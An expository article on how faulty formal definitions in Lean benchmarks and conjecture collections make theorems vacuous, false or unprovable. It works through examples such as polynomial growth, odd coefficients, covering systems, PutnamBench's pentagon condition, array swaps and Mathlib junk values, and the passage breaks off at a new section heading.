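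The file now includes a theorem about the failure. It states that for any infinite group with a finite generating set, and for every C and d, the growth function exceeds C·nᵈ at some n. According to the comment above the theorem, this holds when d is 0 because the growth function is unbounded, and n = 0 works for any other d. The comment adds that the definition has to exclude n = 0, since an infinite nilpotent group would otherwise contradict Gromov's theorem. The project has since moved the growth definitions into a shared directory, documented in Google DeepMind's *FormalConjecturesForMathlib.Algebra.Group.GrowthFunction*. Other files can now rely on the same definition, so a mistake in it could affect more than one theorem.

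The corrected version agrees with Gromov's definition for finitely generated groups, although Gromov allows fractional radii and exponents and the file uses only natural numbers. For n ≥ 1, rounding an exponent up only loosens the bound, and no new elements appear between one whole radius and the next. Gromov also notes that the choice of generators doesn't matter, so the file needs to require only one suitable generating set.

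### A property that no polynomial has

Another definition in the collection, `HasOddCoeffs`, was supposed to pick out the polynomials with integer coefficients that are all odd. *Formal Conjectures* gives both versions of the condition:

```
-- first version
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)

-- corrected version
∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

In Mathlib, `f.coeff i` is the coefficient of xⁱ and is defined for every natural number i. The coefficients of 1 + x are therefore 1, 1, 0, 0, and so on. Every polynomial has zero coefficients above its degree, and 0 is even, so no polynomial satisfies the first version, which requires all coefficients to be odd. On paper, "all coefficients" means the ones someone would write down, so the corrected version stops at the degree.

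The narrowest possible definition is a predicate that nothing satisfies. Its effect on a theorem depends on whether the theorem is about all objects that satisfy the predicate or about the existence of one.

No polynomial of even degree with odd coefficients has a rational root, and the proof is a short argument about odd and even numbers. With the first version of `HasOddCoeffs`, this theorem becomes vacuous, because no polynomial satisfies its hypotheses. The proof then needs no argument about roots. The coefficient just above the degree is 0, the hypothesis requires it to be odd, and the conclusion follows from that contradiction. The same proof would show that every polynomial of even degree with odd coefficients does have a rational root, which is consistent with the theorem because no such polynomials exist under this definition.

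The claim that some polynomial with odd coefficients has a rational root is also true, since 1 + x has the root −1. Under the first version of the definition it is false, and Lean can prove its negation. A definition that nothing satisfies can therefore make an open problem look solved, because a conjecture about all such polynomials becomes easy to prove and a conjecture that one exists becomes easy to disprove. A short test lemma, such as one stating that 1 + x has odd coefficients, would have exposed the mistake.

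At the other extreme, everything satisfies the definition, as with the line that set `IsCauchy` to `True`. A theorem is then trivial if its conclusion is that property. If the property is a hypothesis instead, the hypothesis excludes nothing, and the theorem is likely to be false if it needed the correct one.

### Hypotheses that contradict each other

A combination of hypotheses can also make a theorem vacuous. A CombiBench problem from the shortlist for the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad concerns an infinite word W, made up of the letters a and b, whose minimal period N is greater than 2ⁿ for some positive integer n. A finite word U is ubiquitous if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all appear in W, and the task is to prove that there are at least n ubiquitous words.

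The early Lean version, which Ammanamanchi and colleagues reproduce, described N with three hypotheses:

```
(hN  : 2 ^ n.1 < N)
(hW  : Function.Periodic W N)
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')
```

The third was supposed to make N the minimal period. It can be turned into a contradiction in a few steps:

1. Since n is at least 1, 2ⁿ is at least 2, so `hN` implies that N is at least 3.
2. Because 0 is less than N, `hW'` applies to 0 and implies that 0 is not a period of W.
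3. But in Mathlib 0 is a period of every function, as Lean can prove with `rfl`.

A proof can then use the tactic `exfalso`, which replaces any goal with the task of proving a contradiction. The audit includes a model-generated proof that does this without mentioning the letters of the word or the ubiquitous words that the problem is about. The kernel correctly accepts this proof.

None of the three lines is contradictory by itself. `hW'` can hold only when N is 0, because then there is no smaller N' to check, but `hN` rules that out. A reviewer who reads the hypotheses one at a time could easily miss the conflict.

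The case also shows how a "not" reverses the effect of widening a definition. Mathlib's notion of a period is wider than the problem's because it includes 0. A wider predicate in a hypothesis normally makes a theorem stronger, but here it follows a "not", so the hypothesis becomes harder to satisfy and the theorem becomes so weak that it has no content. A prover gets full credit for a problem like this and none for one that a faulty definition has made false, so such mistakes can raise or lower a benchmark score.

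### When a proof can be rescued

A proof that uses a wrong definition D is sometimes still useful. One way to use it is to keep the theorem unchanged and prove a separate lemma relating D to the standard definition D*. If D is in the hypothesis, we need to prove that every object within the theorem's scope that satisfies D* also satisfies D. If D is in the conclusion, we need the converse, that D implies D*, for the objects the theorem produces. When the two definitions agree on all the objects in question, one equivalence theorem is enough for both cases.

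Such a lemma is easy to prove for some variants of polynomial growth. Suppose another project avoided the problem at zero by requiring the growth function to be at most C·(n + 1)ᵈ for every n ≥ 0. A group that satisfies this also satisfies the corrected version with constant 2ᵈ·C, because n + 1 is at most 2n for n ≥ 1. Conversely, a group that satisfies the corrected version satisfies this one, because (n + 1)ᵈ is at least nᵈ, and the bound holds at n = 0 as long as the constant is at least 1. Theorems about either version therefore carry over to the other.

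No lemma of this kind can repair the one-line proof of Gromov's main theorem. Every finite group has polynomial growth, but the theorem is only substantial for infinite groups, and no infinite group satisfied the first version of the definition.

If a theorem claims that something exists, looking at the object constructed in the proof may be enough to tell whether the proof can be adapted to the standard definition. Suppose the file counts 1 as prime, and someone proves that every n > 1 has a prime factor. A proof that uses 1 as the factor does not help prove the intended theorem. But if the proof uses the smallest factor greater than 1, that factor is prime in the standard sense, and a short extra argument completes the proof.

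Another way to find out which proofs relied on a wrong definition is to correct the definition and run the proofs again. Lean reports the steps that no longer work, although a failed step may need only a small repair.

With the corrected `HasOddCoeffs`, the vacuous proof of the theorem about rational roots fails, because the condition no longer covers the coefficient just above the degree. The ordinary proof needs only the coefficients up to the degree. If a polynomial of even degree m had the root p/q in lowest terms, multiplying the equation by qᵐ would give a sum of m + 1 integers equal to 0. If p and q are both odd, every term is odd, and an odd number of odd terms has an odd sum. If one of them is even and m is at least 2, exactly one term is odd, so the sum is again odd. If m is 0, the polynomial is an odd constant and has no root. A Lean proof along these lines would still work after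 the correction, with little more than added proofs that each coefficient it uses lies within the degree. The `exfalso` proof of the CombiBench problem fails once the condition 0 < N' is added, because `hW'` would then apply to 0 only if 0 were less than 0.

If a formal statement has an unintended extra hypothesis, a proof that never uses it also proves the stronger statement without it. Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, an AI prover developed by the company Harmonic, to prove Erdős problem 124 as stated in the Formal Conjectures collection. That statement had an unintended extra hypothesis, but *Formal Conjectures* reports that Aristotle's proof did not rely on it, so the hypothesis could be removed. However, Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the formulation as weaker than Erdős intended, so removing the hypothesis may not have been enough to settle his question.

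A project that corrects a definition also has to keep track of which proofs belong to which version. Formal Conjectures never changes a published benchmark snapshot, and puts corrections into the next one. This makes old scores reproducible, but a proof of the old statement doesn't count as a proof of the corrected one until someone checks it against the new definition.

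## Errors in definitions written for one file or project

`HasPolynomialGrowth`, which was wrong at zero, and `HasOddCoeffs`, which was wrong above the degree, were local definitions that contributors wrote for one collection of conjectures. A Mathlib definition usually has many proved lemmas about it, and a serious mistake in the definition is likely to make some of their proofs fail. A local definition in a benchmark file may be used in only one theorem, and if that theorem ends in `sorry`, nobody may ever have used the definition in a proof.

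### Why authors write their own definitions

People often write their own definition because the library lacks the notion, as Mathlib lacked perfect sets when ProofNet first appeared. Benchmark organizers expect this. Lean's own benchmark, lean-eval, allows "perhaps a page or so of additional setup" on top of Mathlib. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* presents a benchmark of 68 open problems that Paul Erdős posed or popularized, each of which must be possible to state with Mathlib's definitions or short auxiliary ones.

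Adding the notion to Mathlib first would take time. According to *Formal Conjectures*, new material has to pass Mathlib's review and appear in a monthly release, and then the project has to upgrade to that release. Some notions are also too specialized for Mathlib unless someone generalizes them, and a new theory may need several rewrites before its authors find a good form for it. The project therefore keeps 251 files of its own definitions and lemmas, on subjects such as Latin squares, busy beaver numbers and the density of sets of natural numbers, and gradually moves them to Mathlib.

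Writing a formal definition can force a choice that the source text leaves open, and that choice can change whether a statement is true. The density of a set of natural numbers is the limit, as n grows, of the proportion of the numbers up to n that belong to the set. That limit may not exist, so mathematicians also use upper and lower density, which are the largest and smallest values that the proportion approaches along some increasing sequence of n. The first part of Erdős problem 741 refers only to "density". According to Adamczewski and Bloom, an AI agent disproved the statement for density defined as the limit and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density is still open.

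Software benchmarks may also need their own definitions because their theorems can be about programs from another verification system, whose arrays and machine integers have no exact counterpart in Mathlib. Whoever translates the programs then has to translate those definitions too.

### A missing side condition

A covering system is a finite collection of congruence classes that together contain every integer. For example, every integer belongs to at least one of the classes 0 mod 2, 0 mod 3, 1 mod 4, 5 mod 6 and 7 mod 12. This system is called distinct because its moduli are all different. Erdős and John Selfridge asked whether a distinct covering system can have only odd moduli. This is problem 7 in the online catalogue of Erdős's problems.

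The usual definition requires 1 < d₁ < d₂ < … < dₜ, so the moduli must be greater than 1 as well as different from each other. A Lean file that left out the condition 1 < d₁ might look like this:

```
structure CoveringSystem where
  moduli : Finset ℕ
  residue : ℕ → ℤ
  covers : ∀ x : ℤ, ∃ d ∈ moduli, (d : ℤ) ∣ x - residue d

theorem erdos_7 :
    ∃ C : CoveringSystem, ∀ d ∈ C.moduli, Odd d := by
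  sorry
```

Here `moduli` is a finite set, so no modulus can occur twice, and `residue` assigns one class to each modulus. The condition `covers` requires every integer x to lie in one of these classes.

The single class 0 mod 1 proves this theorem. It contains every integer, because 1 divides every integer, and its only modulus is 1, which is odd. The proof has nothing to do with the question that Erdős and Selfridge asked. The repair is one more condition in the structure:

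```
  one_lt : ∀ d ∈ moduli, 1 < d
```

The same omission affects other questions about covering systems differently. Andrzej Schinzel asked whether every distinct covering system must contain two moduli of which one divides the other. With modulus 1 allowed, the answer is trivially no, because the class 0 mod 1 is a covering system with only one modulus. Erdős also asked whether the smallest modulus can be arbitrarily large, and Bob Hough proved that it can't. His theorem remains true despite the omission, because the extra systems all have a smallest modulus of 0 or 1 (Lean's ℕ includes 0) and so cannot exceed his bound. Someone who needed only Hough's theorem might never notice the mistake.

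A project can also put the side condition in the theorem. Erdős problem 274 is whether two or more non-overlapping cosets, all of different sizes, can cover a group. (A coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup. For example, the integers that are 1 mod 4 are the multiples of 4 shifted by 1.) The local definition in *Formal Conjectures*, `Group.ExactCovering`, allows the whole group as a single coset. This covering would answer the question trivially, since there are no two sizes to compare, so the theorem excludes it with the condition `1 < Fintype.card ι`, where `ι` is the set that labels the cosets. But anyone who uses `Group.ExactCovering` in another theorem has to consider whether that theorem needs the condition too.

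A missing condition can also make a true claim unprovable. *MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that attempts proofs in Lean and looks for a checked disproof when a statement appears to be false. One of the paper's test sets, NTP4VC, contains 600 verification conditions, which are logical claims that must be proved to show that a program meets its specification. They were translated into Lean from Why3, a platform for verifying programs.

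One of these conditions is that computing n − 1 does not overflow when n is the length of an array in a 32-bit program. The translated definitions never state that an array's length is at least 0, so they allow a length of −2,147,483,648, the lowest signed 32-bit integer, and subtracting 1 from that overflows. Any programmer would take it for granted that lengths are not negative, but in Lean the condition has to be stated. Li and colleagues suggest adding it, since the same translated library already includes it for 63-bit arrays.

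### Five equal steps that do not make a pentagon

A definition may replace the intended notion with a property of the intended objects. This is safe only if no other object the theorem covers has that property.

Problem B1 of the 1974 Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, is about five points on a circle of radius 1. The task is to prove that the sum of their pairwise distances is as large as possible exactly when the points form a regular pentagon. PutnamBench, a benchmark of 672 Putnam problems in Lean, expresses "regular pentagon" with the following condition on the points p:

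```
∃ (B > 0) (o : Equiv.Perm (Fin 5)),
  ∀ i, dist (p (o i)) (p (o (i + 1))) = B
```

The permutation `o` puts the five points in some order. The second line requires each point to be at the same distance B from the next. In `Fin 5`, which consists of the numbers 0 to 4, adding 1 to 4 gives 0, so the last point must also be at distance B from the first. This means someone can visit all five points and return to the start in five steps of equal length.

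The vertices of a regular pentagon have this property, but Li and colleagues found that an equilateral triangle with two doubled vertices has it too. The triangle's vertices P, Q and R lie on the circle, and each side has length √3. Two of the five points are at P, two are at Q and one is at R.

1. Visit the points in the order P, Q, P, Q, R and return to P. The two visits to P are to different points of the five, although they are in the same place, and likewise for Q.
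2. The steps are PQ, QP, PQ, QR and RP. Each has length √3, so the condition holds with B = √3.
3. Five points have ten pairwise distances. The two points at P are at distance 0 from each other, as are the two at Q, and the other eight distances are √3. The sum is 8√3, about 13.86.
4. A regular pentagon on the same circle has five sides of about 1.18 and five diagonals of about 1.90, and the sum is about 15.39.

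The doubled triangle therefore satisfies the condition without having the largest sum, so the formal theorem is false. The definition covers more cases than intended, which makes the theorem too strong in this direction. The other direction is still true, because points with the largest possible sum form a regular pentagon and so satisfy the condition.

The condition B > 0 already excludes one degenerate case, five copies of the same point. Li and colleagues propose to exclude the rest by requiring the five points to be distinct, which is enough. Moving a fixed distance between points of a circle means turning by a fixed angle θ, of at most 180°, in either direction. Five turns that end at the starting point must add up to a whole number of full circles.

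- If all five turns go the same way, 5θ is a multiple of 360°, so θ is 72° or 144°. The points are then the vertices of a regular pentagon.
- If four turns go one way and one goes back, 3θ is a multiple of 360°, so θ is 120° and the points form a triangle with two doubled vertices.
- If three turns go one way and two go back, θ itself would have to be a multiple of 360°, which is impossible.

The doubled triangle is thus the only false pentagon on the circle, and requiring distinct points removes it. The repaired condition is still correct only for points on the circle. A square with an equilateral triangle on top has five distinct corners and an outline of five equal sides, but it is not a regular pentagon. Someone who copied the repaired condition into a theorem about arbitrary points in the plane would again have a definition that differs from the standard one.

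### A swap that reads the wrong array

The NTP4VC benchmark has a definition for programs that swap two entries of an array, as many sorting programs do. In this definition `a1` is the array before the swap, `a2` is the array after it, and `i` and `j` are the two positions:

```
abbrev arrayExchange {α} [Inhabited α]
    (a1 a2 : List α) (i j : Int) : Prop :=
  let i' := i.toNat; let j' := j.toNat;
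  a1 = (a2.set i' a1[j']!).set j' (a1[i']!)
```

Here `a1[j']!` is the entry of `a1` at position `j'`, and `a2.set i' x` is `a2` with the entry at position `i'` replaced by `x`. The last line starts from the new array, writes the old array's entry j into position i and its entry i into position j, and requires the result to equal the old array.

That is the wrong equation. Both of the new array's entries at i and j get overwritten before the comparison, so they can be anything. Suppose i and j are different positions in the array. The entry of the result at position i is the old entry j, and it has to equal the old entry i. The equation therefore holds exactly when the two old entries were equal and the arrays agree everywhere else. For arrays of length 2 with a swap of both entries, this gives:

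| Old array | New array | Correct swap? | `arrayExchange` holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2] | [2, 1] | Yes | No |
| [5, 5] | [5, 5] | Yes | Yes |
| [5, 5] | [7, 9] | No | Yes |

Five verification conditions use this definition as a hypothesis. The conclusion of each is either that the array is still sorted after a swap or that it is a permutation of the old array, meaning it has the same entries in some order. The permutation conclusion fails in the last row of the table, because [7, 9] is not a permutation of [5, 5]. Replacing [7, 9] with [9, 7] gives an array that is no longer sorted.

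Li and colleagues point out that the definition leaves the new array's entries at i and j unconstrained. The first row shows that the definition also excludes every swap of two different values. A sorting program relies on those swaps, so even a true theorem with this hypothesis would not have covered them. The definition is incomparable with the intended one, in the terms of the previous section.

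The repair is to compute the new array from the old one:

```
  a2 = (a1.set i' a1[j']!).set j' (a1[i']!)
```

This turns [1, 2] into [2, 1] by writing 2 into the first position and 1 into the second. Using `a2` for every array on the right-hand side of the original equation would also have worked, because swapping the same two entries again restores the old array. The faulty version mixes these two correct versions, and Lean accepts it because both arrays have the same type.

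Two other conditions in NTP4VC contain similar errors, though in unnamed expressions. One concerns a search through a slice of a list, from position s up to but not including position e. The translation takes the first e − s entries and then drops the first s of those, when it should take the first e entries and then drop the first s. With s = 2 and e = 4, the list [10, 20, 30, 40, 50] should give [30, 40], but the translation gives the empty list. The two expressions agree when s is 0, which is how the search in this program starts, so the claim fails only after the first recursive call.

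The other error comes from replacing a name with its definition, which is logically harmless as long as the brackets are kept in the text. The program counts the ones in the binary form of a number n, and one step shifts n − A two binary places to the right, where A is an expression that depends on n. The translation omits the brackets around n − A, so Lean shifts only A and subtracts the result from n. For n = 3, which is 11 in binary, the intermediate value should be 2, but the formula without the brackets gives 5.

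### A specification that differs from the textbook

When an AI system writes a program and proves it correct, the specification takes the place of the theorem, and its definitions determine what "correct" means. AlgoVeri is a benchmark of 77 such tasks about classical algorithms. One task asks for the push–relabel algorithm, a standard method for finding the maximum flow from a source node to a sink node in a network. One-way connections called arcs join the nodes, and each arc has a capacity.

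According to Li and colleagues, AlgoVeri's specification treats an arc that occurs twice in the input differently from the textbook definition. Such a difference can change the maximum flow. Suppose the only connection from source to sink is an arc listed first with capacity 3 and then with capacity 2. The maximum flow is 5 if the two entries are parallel connections, but 2 if the second entry replaces the first.

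Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, working inside the MAESTRO system, both first wrote the standard algorithm. Another part of the system ran each program on examples and compared the output with the specification, and both programs passed every test. The system found the mismatch when it tried to prove the programs correct. Some steps could not be proved, and one of the AI workers then constructed a graph on which the program violated the specification. The system kept the specification and changed the code, and with Opus 5 it then proved the new code correct.

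Li and colleagues present this as an example of a proof revealing a bug that tests had missed. The first program did violate the specification, but it was correct by the textbook definition, from which the specification differs. The two definitions agree on networks without repeated arcs, so the proof is still useful there. Someone who wants the textbook's maximum flow has to check that the input lists no arc twice, or merge repeated arcs before running the verified program.

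The rules of the push–relabel task fix the specification, so the system had little choice but to change the code to match it, and the result counts as an ordinary success. The final score doesn't show that the specification differs from the textbook. In NTP4VC the programs were fixed as well, so the faulty array swap showed up as five disproved claims.

### Who writes the definitions behind an announced proof

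The person who announces a proof of a famous conjecture may also have written the formal definitions it uses. A definition as weak as one that allows a covering system to have modulus 1 would then make a trivial proof look like a breakthrough. One protection is to prove a statement that other people wrote before the proof existed.

*Formal Conjectures* reports several announcements in 2026 that met this condition. Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses. He also announced a solution to the Hopf problem, which asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. A formal proof confirmed each result against a statement already in the collection. OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations with an external force can break down in finite time, and its Lean formalization also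 used the collection's statement, changing only imports, attributes, namespace and notation.

Using an older statement makes it very unlikely that someone shaped the definitions to fit the proof, but it does not remove mistakes that were there from the start, such as the one in `HasPolynomialGrowth`. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures therefore check any claimed solution of an open problem by hand, to see whether the proof settles the intended question or only a faulty version of it.

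Even with a trusted statement, a submission could make the conjecture trivially true by redefining a term that the statement depends on. Adamczewski and Bloom guard against this with Comparator, a checking program from the organization that develops Lean. It accepts a proof only if the theorem's statement and every declaration it depends on are identical to those in the trusted copy. People still have to check the trusted copy. Fifty of the benchmark's 68 formal statements come from Formal Conjectures. An automated pipeline produced the other 18, and Thomas Bloom, who runs the online catalogue of Erdős's problems, compared each of those with the original question.

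## Library concepts mistaken for another notion

Authors can avoid many mistakes in local definitions by using Mathlib's, which other people have already tested in proofs. But a sound library definition may still not be the notion the author meant, for three main reasons. Mathlib may use a familiar word for a more general or more restricted concept. An object's type may select a different operation from the one the author intended. Or a function may have a junk value, an arbitrary value that the library assigns outside the function's usual domain.

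### A partition that does not cover the group

Before the Formal Conjectures project wrote `Group.ExactCovering` for Erdős problem 274, the question about covering a group with non-overlapping cosets of different sizes, its file used Mathlib's `Partition`:

```
∃ P : Partition (⊤ : Subgroup G),
  1 < P.parts.ncard ∧
  (∀ A ∈ P.parts, ∃ (s : G) (H : Subgroup G),
    s • (H : Set G) = A) ∧
  P.parts.Pairwise fun A B => #A ≠ #B
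```

Here `⊤` is the whole group, considered as a subgroup of itself. Mathlib defines `Partition` for any complete lattice, which is an ordered set in which every subset has a least upper bound, or supremum. The parts of a partition must have the partitioned object as their supremum. For subsets of G, the supremum is the union, so `Partition` has its ordinary meaning. For subgroups, the supremum is the smallest subgroup that contains all the parts.

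Requiring subgroups to generate a group G is weaker than requiring them to cover it, meaning that their union is G. Subgroups that cover G also generate it, because the subgroup they generate contains their union. The converse fails in ℤ/6, the integers modulo 6 under addition. The subgroups {0, 3} and {0, 2, 4} generate the whole group, because 3 + 4 = 1 and every element is a multiple of 1, but neither subgroup contains 1 or 5.

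Requiring the parts to generate G is a weaker condition than requiring their union to be G, because the parts usually generate a set larger than their union. The comment that now accompanies the definition in *Formal Conjectures* describes generation as "stronger" than union, which is right if it means that generation usually produces the larger set.

The two subgroups of ℤ/6 also satisfy the rest of the first version. They have different sizes and share only the identity, which `Partition` requires of two subgroups instead of disjointness. The clause about cosets adds nothing, since every subgroup is a coset of itself. So ℤ/6 would count as an example of what Erdős asked for, although two subgroups can never be disjoint as sets.

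The first version also placed G outside the question, so a single yes or no had to be correct for every group with more than one element. The answer is yes for ℤ/6 but no for ℤ/2, which has no two nontrivial subgroups. The corrected theorem asks whether some group has such a covering, and it uses this structure:

```
structure Group.ExactCovering (G : Type*) [Group G]
    (ι : Type*) [Fintype ι] where
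  parts : ι → Subgroup G
  reps : ι → G
  nonempty (i : ι) : (parts i : Set G).Nonempty
  disjoint : (Set.univ (α := ι)).PairwiseDisjoint
    fun (i : ι) ↦ reps i • (parts i : Set G)
  covers : ⋃ i, reps i • (parts i : Set G) = Set.univ
```

The annotation `: Set G` turns each subgroup into a plain set, and `reps i •` shifts that set to give a coset. The last two conditions require the cosets to be disjoint and their union to be G. In ℤ/4, for example, {0, 2}, {1} and {3} form an exact covering, but two of the cosets have the same size, so this does not answer Erdős's question. The condition `nonempty` is redundant because every subgroup contains the identity. According to the comment, a `Partition` of G as a set could also express the covering, but it lacks subgroup notions such as the index.

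### "Not a field" and "not a division ring"

Mathlib's version of an algebraic term may include a condition that the author did not want or omit one that the author took for granted. Using `ClusterPt` instead of `AccPt` is a mistake of this kind, and it turns "perfect" into "closed". Li and colleagues found another in FATE-X, the hardest part of the algebra benchmark series *FATE* (2025). Most FATE-X problems require proving a general conclusion from an abstract condition.

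Problem 13 is about a ring R that is not a division ring. (In a division ring, every nonzero element has a multiplicative inverse.) If x² = x for every x without an inverse, the task is to prove that x² = x for every x. The Lean version is:

```
theorem sq_eq_self_of_not_unit {R : Type} [Ring R]
    (h : ¬ IsField R)
    (h2 : ∀ x : R, ¬ IsUnit x → x^2 = x)
    (x : R) : x^2 = x
```

A field is a commutative division ring, and `IsField` includes the commutativity. The hypothesis `h` therefore allows division rings that are not commutative, such as the quaternions. These are numbers of the form a + bi + cj + dk, where i² = j² = k² = −1 and ij = k but ji = −k. They refute the theorem:

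1. Since ij and ji differ, the quaternions are not a field, so `h` holds.
2. Every quaternion except 0 has an inverse, so `h2` only requires that 0² = 0.
3. The conclusion fails for x = i, because i² is −1.

`IsField` is narrower than "division ring", so the theorem, which assumes that R does not satisfy `IsField`, covers more rings than intended. The author may have chosen `IsField` because Mathlib's `DivisionRing R` is a structure that contains an inverse operation, not a proposition, so it can't be negated directly. Li and colleagues suggest assuming instead that R has a nonzero element without an inverse. This leaves out only one ring that isn't a division ring, the ring whose only element is 0, and the conclusion is trivial there.

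Two more FATE-X problems have similar mistakes. Problem 60 is about the associated primes of a quotient R/I, which textbooks often call the associated primes of I. The Lean version uses the associated primes of I itself as a module. The zero ideal of ℤ has none, so it satisfies any condition on all of them, but it is not invertible, which contradicts the theorem. In Problem 23, an irreducible integer polynomial is supposed to have one root on average modulo a prime. The constant 2 is irreducible in ℤ[X] but has no roots. The problem was presumably meant for nonconstant polynomials.

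### When the type selects the operation

In Lean, the meaning of a symbol such as `^` depends on the types around it, so an object with the right entries but the wrong type can result in the wrong operation.

Problem 23 of arXivLean, a benchmark of theorems from recent research papers, is about an n × n matrix whose entries are independent random numbers from one distribution with mean 0 and variance σ², each divided by √n. The claim is that the operator norm of the matrix's k-th power (the largest factor by which that power stretches a vector) tends to σᵏ·√((k+1)ᵏ⁺¹/kᵏ) as n grows. The Lean version writes the matrix as a function `fun i j => …`, which returns the entry in row i and column j, and applies `^ k` to it. Mathlib defines powers of functions value by value, so the statement raises each entry to the k-th power instead of the matrix itself.

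For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the matrix square has rows (7, 10) and (15, 22), while squaring each entry gives rows (1, 4) and (9, 16). This difference makes the theorem false. Suppose every random number is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so that σ = 1, and take k = 2. Dividing each entry by √n and then squaring it gives 1/n. The resulting matrix has norm 1 for every n, but the formula gives √(27/4), or about 2.6.

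The file labeled the expression as a `Matrix`, but the label had no effect. Mathlib defines `Matrix m n α` as the function type `m → n → α`, so Lean accepts a function where it expects a matrix. The library's documentation advises against writing matrices as functions, even with a label, and recommends the converter `Matrix.of`. According to Mathlib's *refactor(data/matrix/basic): add matrix.of for type casting*, the converter was added because people could easily confuse the two types, which have different multiplications. The same mistake is possible with bracket notation, where `!![1, 2; 3, 4]` is a matrix, while `![![1, 2], ![3, 4]]` is a vector of vectors and multiplies entry by entry. The maintainers of arXivLean later removed problem 23 from the benchmark.

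Distance has a similar pitfall, which appears in a guide that Voss (2025), in *Documenting lean pitfalls*, presented to the Lean forum. The type `Fin 2 → ℝ` consists of pairs of real numbers, so it looks like the plane. But Mathlib's distance on it is the largest difference between corresponding coordinates. The Euclidean distance belongs to a separate type, `EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 2)`. For the points (0, 0) and (3, 4), the two distances are:

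| Type | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| `Fin 2 → ℝ` | max(3, 4) | 4 |
| `EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 2)` | √(3² + 4²) | 5 |

The distance on `Fin 2 → ℝ` and the Euclidean distance give the same convergent sequences, so theorems about limits and continuity are usually unaffected, but theorems about geometry can fail. For example, no four distinct points in the Euclidean plane are all at the same distance from one another. With the distance on `Fin 2 → ℝ`, any two of the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are at distance 1.

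The type of a numeral can change the meaning of an expression. *Formal Conjectures* gives the example of the benchmark question `1 / 2 * 2 = sorry`, where the solver has to fill in the value. If the solver enters the natural number 0, Lean evaluates the left side in ℕ, where 1 / 2 rounds down to 0, and the equation is true. The equation is also true if the solver enters the rational number 1. The project now declares the type of the answer separately, so the solver's entry cannot change how Lean interprets the question.

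### Values outside the usual domain

A Lean function must return a value for every input of its type, so Mathlib gives many functions values where mathematicians would leave them undefined.

| Expression | Usual meaning | Value in Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 in ℝ | Undefined | 0 |
| √(−4) in ℝ | Undefined | 0 |
| 2 − 3 in ℕ | −1, which is not in ℕ | 0 |
| 1 + 1 + 1 + … in ℝ | Divergent | 0 |
| Derivative at 0 of the absolute value function | Undefined | 0 |

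A junk value can be nonzero. *Some Junk Theorems in Lean*, a collection of provable but surprising statements, includes Mathlib's theorem that the Riemann zeta function at 1 equals (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant.

Li and colleagues found a PutnamBench problem in which a junk value made the theorem false. The problem, from 2017, is to prove that if a power series f(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + … has coefficients that are all 0 or 1, and f(2/3) = 3/2, then f(1/2) is irrational. The file contains `f 1/2` for f(1/2), but Lean parses it as f(1)/2.

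f(1) is the sum of the coefficients, and it diverges because infinitely many of them are 1. If only finitely many were, f(2/3) would be a fraction whose denominator is a power of 3, so it could not equal 3/2. Mathlib gives the divergent sum the value 0, so the theorem amounts to the claim that 0/2 is irrational. On paper, a reader would notice the misplaced brackets because f(1)/2 would have no value, but in Lean it is an ordinary real number.

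Junk values can also enter through notation. During the discussion of Voss's guide, Floris van Doorn posted a proof that the following supremum is 0:

```
⨆ (x : ℝ) (_ : x < -3), x
```

In Mathlib, the notation ⨆ x < −3, x, with x real, stands for two nested suprema, an outer one over all real x and an inner one over all proofs that x < −3. When x is 37, there are no such proofs, so the inner supremum is over an empty set, and Mathlib gives it the value 0. The outer supremum is therefore taken over 0 as well as the numbers below −3, so it equals 0 instead of the −3 most readers would expect.

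### The case for junk values and the objections

The main argument for junk values is that they make lemmas simpler. Gouëzel (2025), in *Higher Order Differential Calculus in Mathlib*, explains that Mathlib sets the derivative to 0 where none exists partly because many lemmas then stay true for functions that are not differentiable. For example, the derivative of −f is always the negative of the derivative of f. If f has no derivative at a point, neither does −f, so the equation reads 0 = −0. Similarly, (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c holds even when c is 0. Users can therefore apply these lemmas without proving that f is differentiable or that c is nonzero.

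When a library assigns the value 0 to quotients and derivatives that are normally undefined, hypotheses appear only in the lemmas that need them. The rule (a/b)·b = a requires b ≠ 0, since the left side is 0 when b = 0. The sum rule for derivatives requires both functions to be differentiable. If f(x) = |x| and g(x) = x − |x|, their sum is x, which has derivative 1 at 0, but the assigned derivatives of f and g at 0 add up to 0.

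The alternatives are less convenient. In the discussion of Voss's guide, Kevin Buzzard compared them for addition on `Fin n`, the numbers from 0 to n − 1, where a sum may be too large. Users could supply a proof each time that the sum is small enough, or addition could return either an optional value, which may be missing, or a junk value. Mathlib's addition instead wraps around, so 2 + 2 = 1 in `Fin 3`, and Buzzard noted that newcomers regularly ask why. He has suggested removing addition from `Fin n`, without success.

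Optional values can also produce odd theorems. *Some Junk Theorems in Lean* uses Mathlib's partial subtraction, which has no value for 2 − 3. Mathlib represents a missing natural number the same way it represents infinity in the extended natural numbers, so Lean can prove that 2 − 3 equals infinity.

The objection to junk values is that the reader of a theorem sees an ordinary formula and gets no warning of them. *Some Junk Theorems in Lean* says that its examples tend to upset mathematicians who don't know type theory, but also that the convention for division seems to be considered best practice. Voss asked whether people should treat the specific values as implementation details, and noted that Mathlib's own lemmas rely on them. Buzzard, who had once written that 0/0 might as well be 37, replied that this was not completely accurate, since some junk values are better than others, and that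 he had meant that some value had to exist. Alex Meiburg proposed an index of junk values and opened a pull request with a file of examples.

The convention makes sense for proving lemmas, but whoever writes the final statement has to take more care. A lemma with a junk value is still a correct theorem about Mathlib's function, though it may not mean what its author intended if it covers inputs the author had tacitly excluded. Natural subtraction is probably riskier than division by zero. Mathematicians know that 1/0 is a problem, but 2 − 3 is −1 in the integers, and nothing in the formula shows that Lean is using ℕ. A static checker can flag many such expressions. The usual repair is to add a hypothesis such as b ≤ a or to do the calculation in the integers.

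### The same text in a new version of Mathlib

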